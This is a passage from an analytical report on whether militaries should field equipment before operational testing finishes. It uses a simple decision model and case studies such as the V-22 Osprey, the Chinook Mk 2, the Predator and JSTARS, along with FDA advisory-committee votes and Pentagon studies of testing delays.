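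Elsewhere in the same report, however, Gilmore wrote that "combat injuries, and not test data" had proved some MRAP models much less protective than others. Testers had been using car-crash dummies, which were unsuited to measuring what happens to a person when a bomb throws a vehicle upward. The two passages are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different stages of the program, but they suggest that the Pentagon needed both tests and reports from the field. Because the Pentagon bought MRAPs in large numbers, the case supports continued testing more than it supports small batches.

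Quade's 2026 report moves the test office closer to limited release as a general policy. He wanted testers to use data from the whole life of a program, including operational use of "Minimum Viable Products", the earliest versions worth having. He also planned to have programs build diagnostics into software so that faults would show up early. Quade was writing under a secretary who had cut the office sharply, so it is hard to know how much of this was his own judgment. But the method has independent support from GAO, which in December 2025 listed involving testers early, testing repeatedly and seeking user feedback throughout as leading practices. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent needs included some of these practices, but its policies for major programs and the middle tier, where most of the money goes, largely did not.

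Harvest HAWK shows how a limited release can mislead, because experience in the field covers only the missions crews happen to fly. When the Navy updated the kit, it proposed only a small operational test, arguing that the system had proved itself in combat. The test office asked for the combat data and found that the missiles generally performed well, but that nearly all the evidence came from daytime attacks at one altitude against stationary targets. The Navy agreed to work with the test office on a trial to fill the gaps.

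A limited release also needs someone to monitor it. In October 2026 GAO reported on a survey of 10 officials, each involved in building a different military AI tool. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage, so the survey cannot give a reliable rate. It does show that officials do not always arrange monitoring before they build a system.

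### A model of the choice

A simple model, created for this report with invented numbers, can show what the choice depends on. It begins with two options: field all the equipment now and rely on users to find any fault, or wait for a trial.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Length of the trial, in months | 6 |
| b | Benefit per month if the equipment is sound | 2 |
| p | Probability that it has a serious fault | 0.3 |
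| h | Harm per month if it has the fault | 5 |
| m | Months of use before users discover the fault | 4 |
| d | Probability that the trial would catch the fault | 0.8 |

Benefit and harm have to be in the same unit, such as casualties avoided and casualties caused.

With probability 1 − p the equipment is sound, and fielding it now gives the troops T extra months of benefit. The expected gain from fielding now is therefore (1 − p)bT. With probability p the equipment has the fault, and its users suffer harm hm before they discover it. Waiting prevents that harm only if the trial catches the fault. If the trial misses it, the troops suffer the same harm later. The expected harm that waiting prevents is therefore pdhm, and fielding now beats waiting when

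(1 − p)bT > pdhm.

With the numbers in the table, the left side is 0.7 × 2 × 6 = 8.4 and the right side is 0.3 × 0.8 × 5 × 4 = 4.8, so it is better to field now. If users took 12 months to find the fault instead of 4, the right side would rise to 14.4 and it would be better to wait. The two sides are equal when users take 7 months to find the fault.

A warning from a test board should raise p, the probability of a serious fault. Suppose early test results raise it from 0.3 to 0.5. Even if users would discover the fault in 4 months, the left side falls to 6 and the right side rises to 8, so the commander should wait. A commander who overrules the board is in effect claiming that the warning does not raise p by much, or that avoiding the delay is worth more than the board supposes.

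The argument that trials never reproduce war implies that d, the trial's chance of catching the fault, is low. If d were zero, waiting for the trial would be pointless. In the 12-month case, waiting stops being worthwhile once d drops below about 47 percent.

A commander can also shorten the trial, which reduces T and probably d as well. Gilmore illustrated this trade-off with test shots at helmets. Testers learn something new from the first shot that fails to penetrate, and the next few show whether it was a fluke, but the eleventh adds much less. If the last two months of a six-month trial add similarly little, the commander may do best to stop after four months.

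### Why a small batch can do better

Now suppose that the trial continues after the equipment goes into use, and that a tenth of the units go out first. The rest follow as soon as either the first tenth has gone m months without showing the fault or the trial has ended without finding it. Assume that a tenth of the units reveal the fault as fast as all of them would. The table gives the expected result of each policy relative to waiting, which scores zero, and higher numbers are better.

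| Policy | Users find the fault in 4 months | Users find the fault in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the trial | 0 | 0 |
| Field everything and stop testing | 3.6 | −6.0 |
| Field everything and keep testing | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Field a tenth and keep testing | 4.0 | 1.7 |

The small batch is the best option in both columns. In the 4-month case, if the equipment is sound, the first tenth is in use for all six months of the trial and the rest for the last two. Given the 30 percent chance of a fault, that early use has an expected value of 3.36. If the equipment has the fault, only a tenth of the users suffer, so the expected harm is 0.6. Waiting has an expected harm of 1.2, because the trial misses the fault one time in five and everyone then gets faulty equipment. The batch is therefore ahead of waiting by 3.36 + (1.2 − 0.6), or about 4.0.

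When users need a year to find the fault, continued testing matters more than the size of the batch. Fielding everything without a trial is the worst policy in the table, but fielding everything with a trial is slightly better than waiting, because most faults are found after 6 months instead of 12. This works only if the trial stays on schedule once the equipment is in use and people act on the results. After the Navy fielded its torpedo software in 2019, it finished the remaining tests more than a year late.

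The batch loses most of its advantage if fewer units take longer to reveal the fault. If a tenth of the units need ten times as long, the batch beats waiting by only 0.12 in either column, and fielding everything is far better in the 4-month case. Which assumption is right depends on the fault. If every unit has the same design flaw, such as an antenna that the enemy can see, the first few users may notice it in a week. But a rare defect could easily go unnoticed, as one could have among the twenty Pershings.

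### What the model leaves out

The model adds up harm month by month and assumes the harm stops once someone discovers the fault, but some harm is permanent. If the Navy loses a submarine because of a faulty torpedo, correcting the software does not bring back the crew. A decision to wait can usually be reversed the following month, an advantage the formula leaves out. But waiting can also do permanent harm if a war starts in the meantime and the army loses a battle because it lacks the weapon.

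The model also adds one person's losses to another's gains regardless of who they are. The commanders who decide to field a weapon seldom use it themselves, and most of those who do use it did not choose the risk. Army Ground Forces had this in mind when it spoke of the "unnecessary hazard" of unproved equipment. But troops do not choose to go without new equipment either, so the objection does not show that waiting is better. It does give commanders a duty to tell users what testers do not yet know, and with a small batch they might be able to ask for volunteers.

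The cost of refitting faulty units is missing as well, and it is a further point in favor of a small batch.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, most of which correspond to variables in the model. One is how often testers' warnings prove correct. A warning should raise p a good deal if boards usually object to faults that later hurt someone, but hardly at all if they object to nearly everything. Test results alone do not settle this. According to DOT&E, 29 percent of the 24 systems in major operational tests in fiscal 2015 failed their reliability requirements. That is close to the 0.3 in the example, but a system can miss its requirement and still be reliable enough for its mission, as DOT&E judged some to be that year.

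People also disagree about how much delay tests cause. Hegseth described weapons "endlessly undergoing testing", while Gilmore said that "fixing the deficiencies causes delays, not the testing". Both may be describing the same programs. If a weapon fails a trial and spends two years in repair, its fault caused the delay, but without the trial, troops would have had the weapon two years sooner, fault included. In the model, T should include only the time that fielding now would save.

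How quickly use reveals faults matters just as much. Supporters of early fielding need faults to appear soon, and supporters of a limited release need them to appear soon even with few units in use. Crews will soon notice an engine that stops, but they may not notice that a missile is poor against moving targets until they have to fire at one. Even then, someone has to report the miss and someone else has to look for the cause.

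The last question is whether the person deciding is impartial, because whoever estimates the benefits and harms can get whichever answer they want. Asman quotes a congressional staffer who compared the Pentagon before 1983 to students who "not only grade their own exams, but make them up as well". The case of the Navy's Remote Multi-Mission Vehicle, an underwater drone that towed a mine-hunting sonar, suggests that an independent test office does not solve the problem. In 2013 the Navy told Congress that the drone's reliability was "substantially exceeding requirements". DOT&E, the independent test office, put it at 31.3 hours between serious failures, less than half of the required 75, and found no sign that it had improved. The Pentagon's acquisition office kept citing 75.3 hours until 2016, when the Navy cancelled the program.

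Testers have interests too, since a test director is likely to get more blame for a fault that slips through than for a useful weapon that arrives six months late. Outsiders can check either side's estimates only if they can see the test results. That became harder in July 2026, when the test office took its annual reports out of public view. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, said in Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) that Congress has "a lot less information to work with" without those reports. He also found it "suspicious" that the Pentagon had cut the test office before asking for a much larger budget, though the timing does not prove a motive.

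## Whether overruled warnings come true

The overruled warnings that people remember are a poor sample for judging how often a test board's warnings come true, and so how much they should worry a commander. After new equipment kills its users, investigators search the files, and in a large organization they can usually find someone who objected, but nobody looks for objections to equipment that works. Advocates of testing still cite the M16, but few people cite the first Pershings, which the Army shipped to Europe uncleared and which their crews found fairly reliable.

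If the commander takes the advice and waits, there is even less evidence of whether the testers were right. They may have prevented a disaster or kept a sound weapon from troops who needed it. Nobody can observe which, because no one used the equipment in the state the testers objected to. The table therefore covers only equipment that went into use.

| | It turned out well | It turned out badly |
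|---|---|---|
| Testers advised waiting | The warning looks needless, and people forget it | An inquiry finds the warning and publishes it |
| Testers advised going ahead | Nobody remarks on it | The fault takes everyone by surprise |

Inquiries and journalists have documented many warnings that came before disasters. Faults that testers missed also leave evidence. GAO's 1988 report *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* concluded that operational tests tended to make weapons look better than they were likely to prove in combat. Hardly anyone records the equipment that worked, whether or not testers had warned about it.

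The value of testers' warnings can be measured by comparing failure rates for systems with and without one. Suppose the armed services field 100 new systems, testers advise waiting on 40 of them, and 18 of the 100 fail badly, including 12 that had drawn a warning. The failure rate is then 30 percent for systems with a warning (12 of 40) and 10 percent for systems without one (6 of 60). Neither the share of failures that had drawn a warning (two-thirds) nor the number of systems that worked despite one (28 of 40) is enough to make this comparison. Even if testers had chosen the 40 systems at random, inquiries would have found an earlier warning for about seven of the 18 failures.

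### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its engines and rotors forward and flies like an airplane. The Marine Corps wanted it to replace helicopters from the 1960s. It crashed twice in 2000, and between the crashes two test organizations reached opposite conclusions about it.

The first crash happened in April, during the operational test. Two aircraft were approaching an airfield at Marana, Arizona, at night, and the second was descending fast at low forward speed. It apparently entered vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. One rotor seems to have lost lift before the other, and the aircraft rolled over and hit the ground, killing 19 Marines.

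Safety engineers had foreseen part of this in 1995, when they listed loss of lift in a fast descent as potentially catastrophic but unlikely, and gave training as the remedy. They did not mention that the aircraft might roll, according to the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, four experts whom the defense secretary appointed. The panel also found that, because of a wording error, the pilots' manual contained nothing about vortex ring state. It had a warning against fast descents at low forward speed, but under the heading of a different problem.

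Program managers had also cut the tests most likely to reveal the danger. The flight-control test plan, which included the work on vortex ring state, covered 103 flight conditions. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) reports that managers reduced these to 49 to save money and time, and that pilots flew only 33. The 16 they skipped were at high weights and at speeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots. The aircraft at Marana lost control at 40 knots. The missing flights might not have exposed the problem, because vortex ring state also depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. Before the crash, test pilots had descended at up to 1,700 feet per minute without trouble. In later tests, they entered vortex ring state at between 2,600 and 3,900 feet per minute.

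In October 2000, the Navy's operational testers judged the V-22 effective, and suitable for use on land, Dady reported for the Navy in *MV-22 Deemed Operationally Effective, Suitable*. They withheld judgment on its use on ships until they had seen a repaired wing-folding mechanism, then approved it for ships too and recommended full-rate production.

Philip Coyle, the director of the Pentagon test office, used the same test data and disagreed. In his report of 17 November, he found the V-22 effective but not suitable. It averaged 0.6 flight hours between failures of any kind, and the Marines required 1.4. The CH-46 helicopter it was to replace averaged 0.89. His other main conclusion, as his office later summarized it, was that pilots needed to do more testing to confirm repairs and investigate vortex ring state.

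Coyle may not have advised anyone to wait. At a press conference on 30 November, the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, claimed that Coyle's report supported production. Brigadier General James Amos, the deputy head of Marine aviation, told reporters there that the Navy's testers, "being operators", understood how an aircraft matures. He said the share of V-22s fit to fly had risen from 57 percent in the trial to 73 percent that month. When a reporter asked whether the maintenance problems made the aircraft riskier to fly, he answered, "It absolutely is not", according to the transcript in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000).

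The Navy's acquisition chief postponed full-rate production because of the reliability problems, but the Marines kept flying the aircraft they had. On 11 December, eleven days after the press conference, one of the aircraft crashed on a training flight in North Carolina, killing its crew of four.

An electrical wire had rubbed through a hydraulic line inside one of the V-22's engine housings. The aircraft was designed to survive that failure, with sluggish controls on one side. The pilots followed the manual and reset the flight control system, but a software error then made the aircraft uncontrollable. A Marine Corps spokesman said the crew had reacted "immediately and correctly" (CNN, 2001).

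Another V-22 had lost a hydraulic line in the same way in February, during the operational test. It had just left the ground, so the pilot landed at once without resetting anything. Mechanics replaced the line, and nobody discovered the software error. Boeing had never tested the software with the hydraulics in that condition. Pilots from the first V-22 squadron told the Los Angeles Times (*Cover-Up Contributed to Osprey Crash, Panel Says*) that the hydraulic flaw had been known for months. They believed it had slipped through because the Marine Corps wanted approval for full production.

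### What Coyle's warning predicted

Coyle had warned that the V-22 broke down too often, and the December accident began with a breakdown. He later showed the Panel to Review the V-22 Program a list of 724 failures from the trial, 177 of which he had marked as having "safety implications". The list treated hydraulic leaks as a fire hazard, not as a possible cause of loss of control. The Navy's safety manager reviewed the list and found that about 15 of the failures matched risks he was already tracking, all rated medium. The panel agreed that Coyle's analysis had revealed no new safety issue, but it also found that hydraulic parts were failing more often than the manufacturers had predicted, which made crews heavily dependent on the backups. Coyle was right about the poor reliability and roughly right about which part of the aircraft was at risk, but he did not know about the software fault.

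A crash is also weaker evidence for a warning than it seems, because new military aircraft often crash. Before the V-22 entered service, it had 77 serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours. At the same stage, the F-14A had 79, the F/A-18 had 61 and the F-16A had 50. The V-22's accidents killed unusually many people, partly because the aircraft carries troops.

The Pentagon grounded the V-22 after the December 2000 crash. According to DOT&E, it did not fly again until 29 May 2002. Engineers also redesigned the engine housings. When operational testers tried the aircraft again in 2005, they considered both problems behind the 2000 crashes resolved, and DOT&E reported that pilots now knew the limits of vortex ring state well. That September the director found the V-22 effective and suitable, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production on the 28th, according to DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey Joint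 Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft*. Amos had been right that the aircraft would mature, but it took almost five years and a redesign. In 2010 DOT&E was still reporting failures in the flight controls, wiring and engine housings.

### The Chinook Mk 2

In November 1993 the Royal Air Force released the Chinook Mk 2, an upgraded transport helicopter, to its squadrons. Software in the helicopter's FADEC (full authority digital engine control) now regulated fuel flow to both engines. The Ministry of Defence's test center at Boscombe Down could not verify that the software was safe. In an internal memo, one of its staff refused to recommend the helicopter for service because of the "unquantifiable risk" from the software. Another memo recommended grounding the fleet. The Chinook Justice Campaign, which wants the case reopened, has published both memos.

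Boscombe Down's crews stopped flying the Chinook Mk 2 in March 1994, resumed in April and stopped again on 1 June. The next day, a Mk 2 hit a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in western Scotland. All 29 people aboard died, including 25 security and intelligence staff from Northern Ireland. According to Shephard Media's *UK Channel 4 news claims documents reveal Chinook HC2 was deemed unsafe*, Boscombe Down's helicopter squadron judged the Mk 2 unsafe in a document dated the day of the crash.

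The RAF had heard these objections and resented them. Within days of the crash, a senior officer drafted a memo complaining that Boscombe Down's stance "contrasts sharply with the considerable efforts being made by the front line". Campaign4Change, a blog that has followed the case, quotes the memo and adds that the RAF thought it desperately needed Chinooks. Boscombe Down's advice is therefore a clearer example of an overruled recommendation than Coyle's.

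Whether the warning came true is disputed. The RAF blamed the two pilots, whom it found negligent "to a gross degree". Journalists at Computer Weekly argued in TechTarget's *RAF JUSTICE* that the RAF had covered up problems with the FADEC. In *The Mull of Kintyre Review*, Philip, Forsyth and colleagues (2011) recommended setting aside the finding of negligence. The defence secretary, Liam Fox, announced their report to the Commons (Hansard, *Mull of Kintyre Review*, 2011). They also recommended that the ministry consider apologising to the pilots' families and reconsider how it transports passengers like those on board, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD publishes independent review of Chinook accident*.

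Clearing the pilots did not show that the software caused the crash, and people still dispute the cause. The helicopter carried no flight recorders, so investigators could not trace the accident to specific faults, as they did for the V-22, where they identified a failed hydraulic line and a software error. Most of the available memos also come from campaigners, who have reason to publish the most alarming ones.

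Boscombe Down's warning was unusual. The testers objected that nobody could say how likely the engines were to fail, but they did not predict a failure. Their objection was true on the day of the release and would have remained true if the helicopter had never crashed.

### The Predator drone

The Predator is the best example of a weapon that succeeded after a bad test verdict. The slow, propeller-driven drone began as a reconnaissance aircraft, and the Air Force had already used it over Kosovo in 1999, before its operational test in October 2000. In September 2001, shortly before the war in Afghanistan, the test office reported that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*. The Air Force's own testers also saw a troubled program but thought the drone effective and suitable enough, Inside Defense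 reported.

The Predator did have serious faults. It could not take off in rain, snow, ice, fog or frost. According to the Southeast Missourian, one in eight of the Air Force's Predators crashed within six months around the start of the war. But in November 2001 a Predator operated by the CIA helped destroy an al-Qaeda compound near Kabul with Hellfire missiles. The White House then asked for $158 million to upgrade the existing drones and buy 22 more.

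The testers could be right about the Predator's faults and the drone could still succeed, for three reasons. Crews learned to work around the faults, for instance by flying only in perfect weather, as AccessWDUN reported. The Predator has nobody aboard, so a crash costs money and leaves a gap in surveillance but kills no crew. Finally, the drone became famous as an armed aircraft, which is not the version the testers examined. DOT&E noted that the trial covered the unarmed reconnaissance version, and that engineers first showed the drone could launch a Hellfire missile in 2001.

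Thomas Christie, Coyle's successor as director, wrote that the program had to correct the faults "if the Predator system is to be effective and suitable". He was asking for repairs to a drone that had already been in use for years. Commanders in Afghanistan found it useful despite its faults because they compared it with having no drone, whereas the testers had compared it with its written requirements.

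### The JSTARS radar aircraft

JSTARS is a converted Boeing 707 with a radar that tracks vehicles on the ground. In December 1990, when development testing was only half finished, both prototypes were ordered to the Persian Gulf. The test crews were the only trained operators, so the services had to prepare 30 from the Army and 40 from the Air Force in about three weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joint STARS Does Its Stuff*.

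JSTARS flew its first mission on 14 January 1991, two days before the air offensive. According to Tagg's *JSTARS plays critical role in Operation Desert Storm* (2015), commanders were desperate for targets and had nothing else that could find vehicles at long range, at night and in nearly all weather. The deployment consisted of only two aircraft and six interim ground stations (GAO, *Tactical Intelligence*, 1993). By most accounts it was a success, although the immature system could not serve the Army and the Air Force equally well at the same time.

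No public document shows that a test board advised against sending the prototypes, so the Gulf deployment is not evidence of whether overruled warnings come true. It does show that early use can interfere with unfinished testing. General Ronald Fogleman of the Air Force called the war "very disruptive" to the system's testing and development, according to Aviation Week's *LESS DISRUPTIVE*.

Five years later the Air Force again deployed JSTARS before operational testing was complete. The full operational test was scheduled for November 1995, but the Air Force sent two aircraft to support the peacekeeping operation in Bosnia, and testers evaluated them there instead. On 20 September 1996 Coyle reported that JSTARS was "unsuitable" as tested, and effective only for operations other than war. Five days later the under secretary for acquisition approved full-rate production of a planned 19 aircraft,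 as the law allowed.

GAO's *Tactical Intelligence* (1997), a later report under the same title, found that JSTARS had clearly met 18 of 71 criteria, may have met another seven, and had clearly missed 19. The testers could not judge the remaining 27. Even these results overstated the system's performance, because the contractors had sent about 80 employees to Bosnia, and three or four of their engineers flew on every mission to keep the equipment running. The law on operational tests would not have allowed such help. GAO thought the Pentagon could have kept building the aircraft at a low rate until the remaining questions were answered. It also noted that the White House was trying to sell JSTARS to NATO at the time.

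The Air Force's evaluators called JSTARS effective and suitable. The test office, DOT&E, replied that little had moved on the ground in Bosnia, so nobody had seen how the system would cope with a fast-moving battle. DOT&E did acknowledge the aircraft's "military utility" in both operations, according to FlightGlobal.

The Air Force flew JSTARS in several more wars and retired the last one in 2023. That long service counts against treating Coyle's verdict of "unsuitable" as a prediction of failure, but it does not show that approving full production in 1996 was right. The choice then was between full-rate and low-rate production, and waiting another year would not have taken any aircraft from the commanders who were already using them.

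### Counting votes on drugs

Four famous cases cannot show how often overruled warnings come true. Drug approval records come closer, because the FDA's advisory committee votes and the agency's decisions are both public, so a count can include forgotten warnings.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) reports that the FDA departed from its committees' advice 22 percent of the time. The agency was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those disagreements, so most of the recommendations it overruled in this period were to go ahead.

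*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng, Russo and Kesselheim, 2023) found that the agency's actions matched 88 percent of committee votes from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved the drug or new use after 97 percent of favorable votes and declined to approve it after 67 percent of unfavorable ones. It therefore overruled a much larger share of "no" votes than of "yes" votes, which seems to contradict the earlier study.

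The most likely explanation is timing. The FDA often turns a drug down after a favorable vote, asks the manufacturer for more data and approves it a year or two later. This counts as overruling the committee at the first decision but as agreement at the final one. Similarly, if a drug receives a "no" vote and wins approval later with better evidence, the FDA has not overruled the committee, because the manufacturer has done what the committee wanted. A third is therefore probably an upper limit on how often the FDA truly overrules a vote against a drug.

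Both studies measure how often officials follow advice, but they don't follow patients to see whether the committee or the agency was right. The problem of missing outcomes also remains, because few people take a drug that the FDA rejects, so nobody learns what it would have done.

### Aducanumab

The best-known recent case is aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped its two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, the company concluded that a high dose had slowed decline in one trial but not in the other.

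In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The agency approved the drug on 7 June 2021 through accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a marker likely to predict a benefit, in this case amyloid, provided that the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The committee had not voted on that route. Three of its members resigned within days of the approval, including Aaron Kesselheim, who co-wrote the 2023 count of votes.

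Few patients took aducanumab. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage of it to patients enrolled in trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, and said its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

The committee had said that the evidence did not show a benefit from aducanumab, and this was still true when Biogen withdrew the drug, because the trial that could have settled the question never finished. The withdrawal alone therefore does not show that the warning came true. A related drug, lecanemab, also clears amyloid and modestly slowed decline in a large trial, and the committee endorsed it unanimously in 2023. Lecanemab's results make the FDA's reliance on amyloid look more reasonable than it did in 2021, though they cannot show that aducanumab worked.

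The FDA overruled more committee votes in 2025. In May a committee voted 5 to 4 that the benefits of UGN-102, a treatment for a form of bladder cancer, did not outweigh its risks, and the FDA approved it in June. In July a committee voted against two combinations that included Blenrep, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma that can damage eyesight. In October the FDA approved one of them for a narrower group of patients than the manufacturer had wanted. This was a form of limited release, so the agency took part of the committee's advice. It is too early to judge the results of either decision.

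Such votes are becoming rarer. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said he wanted to move away from holding meetings on individual drugs. With fewer votes, the agency has fewer occasions to overrule a committee, and outsiders have fewer cases to count.

### How much a warning should count

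The testers in these cases were better at finding weaknesses than at predicting consequences. Coyle was right that the V-22 was unreliable, and Christie was right that the Predator had serious shortcomings. But nobody predicted the combination of faults that destroyed the V-22 in December, and the Predator's faults mattered less in war than its test report suggested. For a commander, a warning is probably a good guide to where trouble may start but a much poorer one to how bad it will be. That depends on who is aboard, whether users can avoid the fault and what they would have to use instead.

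A commander also seldom gets just one opinion. For the V-22, the Predator and JSTARS, the armed services' own testers passed the equipment and the Pentagon test office failed it, largely on the same evidence. They disagreed partly because the Navy's testers, according to Amos, expected the V-22 to improve, while Coyle judged it as it was. Both judgments can be right, in which case it matters whether the repairs come before or after people depend on the equipment.

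The model in the previous section gives a rough idea of how accurate warnings must be to justify waiting. In its first example, the chance of a serious fault was 30 percent, and waiting becomes better than fielding now once that chance passes about 43 percent. The odds of a fault must therefore rise from 3:7 to 3:4, a factor of 1.75. A warning is enough to change the decision if testers object to faulty equipment at least 1.75 times as often as they object to sound equipment. The testers in the invented example of 100 systems were just above this threshold, since they objected to 67 percent of the systems that failed and 34 percent of those that worked. A board's warnings can thus be worth obeying even when most are needless, as 28 of the 40 were in this example.

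The famous cases cannot show how well a test board's warnings predict failure, because they were not chosen to include equipment that worked well despite testers' objections. A researcher could estimate this from the reports that the Pentagon test office has sent to Congress since the 1980s, by tracing how every weapon the office judged, favorably or not, later performed in service.

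## How much delay testing causes

Supporters of early fielding say that operational trials keep good equipment from the troops. The strength of that argument depends on how many months a trial adds. Those months can include waiting for a test range or a participating unit, running the trial, and fixing any faults the testers find.

### The test office's count of late programs

In 2011 Michael Gilmore, the director of the Pentagon test office, tried to settle the matter by counting. Acquisition officials kept complaining that testing made programs slower and more expensive. His staff examined 67 major programs that had run well behind schedule or had breached the Nunn-McCurdy limits, which oblige the Pentagon to notify Congress when a weapon's unit cost rises too far. In DOT&E's *FY 2011 Annual Report* (2011), they sorted the causes of delay into five categories:

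- problems in development or manufacturing, such as faulty software or poor quality control
- problems with scheduling or funding
- poor performance in developmental tests
- poor performance in operational tests
- difficulty in carrying out a test, for example because no range was available

A study of 67 programs found 158 instances of delay, more than two per program. In 56 of the programs (84 percent), the weapon had performed badly in a developmental test, an operational test or both. Difficulty in carrying out a test had delayed eight programs (12 percent), and it was the sole cause of delay in only one of them. The Army had postponed the trial of a battlefield messaging network for a year because the unit assigned to it had deployed, but this did not delay the version of the network that ran over satellites.

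Thirty-seven programs ran more than three years late, and the longest delay was 15 years. The office measured each delay from the program's previous schedule, so many of these weapons were probably even further behind their original schedules.

Gilmore's staff also found that operational testing added an average of 0.65 percent to the total cost of acquisition across 78 programs, which would be $65 million for a $10 billion program. Only seven of the 78 spent more than 1.5 percent. The share tended to be high when the equipment was cheap, as with an aircrew helmet whose whole program cost $8.4 million. But managers pay for operational testing near the end of development, when they have little money left, and it can take up a large part of that year's budget. They may have to pay for repairs at the same time, which helps explain why they resent the testing.

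### How far to trust the count

The office was judging itself, and its own staff chose the category for each delay. But Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of acquisition, had a separate team look into the complaints. According to DOT&E, both studies indicated that testing did not cause major delays or drive undue costs. Gilmore summarized both studies himself, but he could hardly have misreported their main conclusion, because he and Carter signed a joint memorandum on the findings. Carter's team considered most of the friction between testers and program managers normal and healthy. It was more critical of how the Pentagon sets requirements, a process it called "broken". A review for the secretary of the Army found that the Army had terminated 22 major programs between 1990 and 2010. The review did not list testing among the reasons.

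GAO, which is outside the Pentagon, takes a similar view. In its December 2025 report on test policy, GAO noted that programs often cite problems discovered in testing as a reason for delay, but called testing "just the 'canary in the coal mine'". It explained that programs begin with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in tests, and that these plans fail when tests reveal faults.

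A more serious weakness of the count is that the office measured delay against a schedule. If a program sets aside a year for its operational trial and the trial takes a year, testing counts as having caused no delay, even if the weapon was sound and troops could have had it a year earlier. Hegseth's complaint about endless testing is at least partly about that year. The office also counted causes without saying how many months each had added, so a two-week wait for a range and a three-year redesign would each count as one instance. The figures are good evidence that difficulty in holding a test is seldom the only reason a major weapon runs late, but they do not show how much sooner troops would have had their weapons without trials.

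American law reduces the harm from this delay because only mass production has to wait for the trial. Troops can use equipment from the early batches in the meantime, as the Marines did with the F-35.

### When testers found the fault

If a trial reveals a fault that takes two years to repair, it helps to know whether anyone could have found it sooner. In 2010 Congress was concerned that operational testers kept discovering problems that developmental testers should have caught, and Gilmore's office began to review such cases every year. For 2013, DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* lists 44 programs with significant problems.

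| When testers found the problem | What program managers did | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the operational test | Had no earlier warning from tests | 12 |
| In a developmental test, then again in the operational test | Went ahead with the operational test anyway | 10 |
| In early tests | Postponed the operational test to make repairs | 6 |
| In early tests | Still had time to make repairs before the operational test | 16 |

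The operational test was the first to reveal the problem in only about a quarter of these programs. In ten others, the managers held a trial although developmental testers had already found the problem. They could have avoided spending time on a trial that confirmed it by making the repairs first. Abolishing operational tests would not have removed any of these 32 known problems. However, the table leaves out programs that passed their trials without trouble, which are the ones a trial is most likely to have delayed without preventing any problems.

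Gilmore thought that most of the late discoveries were also avoidable. One was a coding error in the Navy's submarine sonar. In active mode, the sonar sends out pings and listens for echoes, and the error made it almost impossible to detect ships where sound reverberated strongly. Developmental testers had worked in easier conditions and missed it. The Navy discovered the error only hours before the operational trial, tested the rest of the sonar as planned, and wrote a correction afterward. The error delayed approval of one function.

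A trial of sonar buoys, which patrol aircraft drop to search for submarines, caused a more measurable delay. Crews learned that a real submarine could look very different on their screens depending on the waters and the type of target. Developmental testers had worked only in an environment where they could not have noticed this. The Navy had to discard data from a test in May 2013. It changed how it planned to use the buoys, gave the crews more training and repeated the trial that October. Without the trial, the fleet might have had the buoys five months sooner, but with crews who had not learned to recognize their targets.

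Skipping tests does not always save time either. The Pentagon built a database of fingerprints and other biometric records to meet an urgent wartime need, and did not give it a formal operational test for more than ten years. Between 2010 and August 2013, officials tried four times to install an upgrade and failed each time. The last attempt cut important connections to users, some of whom then could not get timely and accurate matches. The director of the responsible agency recommended going back to the old version. DOT&E concluded that developmental tests should have revealed the problems beforehand.

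Managers can also set aside time to repair faults. According to DOT&E, half of the programs that did so met their reliability requirements, compared with 22 percent of those that did not. Better managers may be more likely both to plan for repairs and to build reliable equipment, so the repair time may not explain the whole difference.

### Weapons produced before the results were in

In the early 1980s the Pentagon often started producing weapons before it had finished testing them. GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985) covers five weapons: the F/A-18 fighter, the HARM anti-radar missile, an air-launched cruise missile, the B-1B bomber and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Pentagon began producing all five without the operational test results it needed to judge how they would perform. GAO chose them because they were being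 developed and produced at the same time and because Congress was interested in them, so they are not a fair sample of all weapons.

The Navy's testers gave the F/A-18 a shortened trial in March 1980 and told the chief of naval operations that the aircraft was too immature for a valid assessment. The secretary of defense approved 25 aircraft anyway. In June 1981 he approved full production of the fighter version, although the testers had warned in 1977 against any major purchase of a carrier aircraft that nobody had operationally tested at sea. The Navy later had to make what GAO called expensive retrofits. GAO's report gives only one figure, $28.5 million in the 1984 budget, and that money also paid for unrelated changes and improvements. The sum is small for a fighter program costing billions, and GAO acknowledged that the full effect of the early production was hard to identify.

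The Pentagon replied that cost and urgency had justified going ahead, and that in almost all cases it had limited production until test results were available. Congress sometimes imposed its own limits. A House committee refused to pay for the first 80 HARM missiles, partly because there were too few test results. A year later it provided the money on condition that the secretary certify the missile as ready. He did so in December 1980. By then the Navy's operational testers had done little more than watch the developers' test firings, and 13 of the 18 firings had succeeded.

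### The Sergeant York

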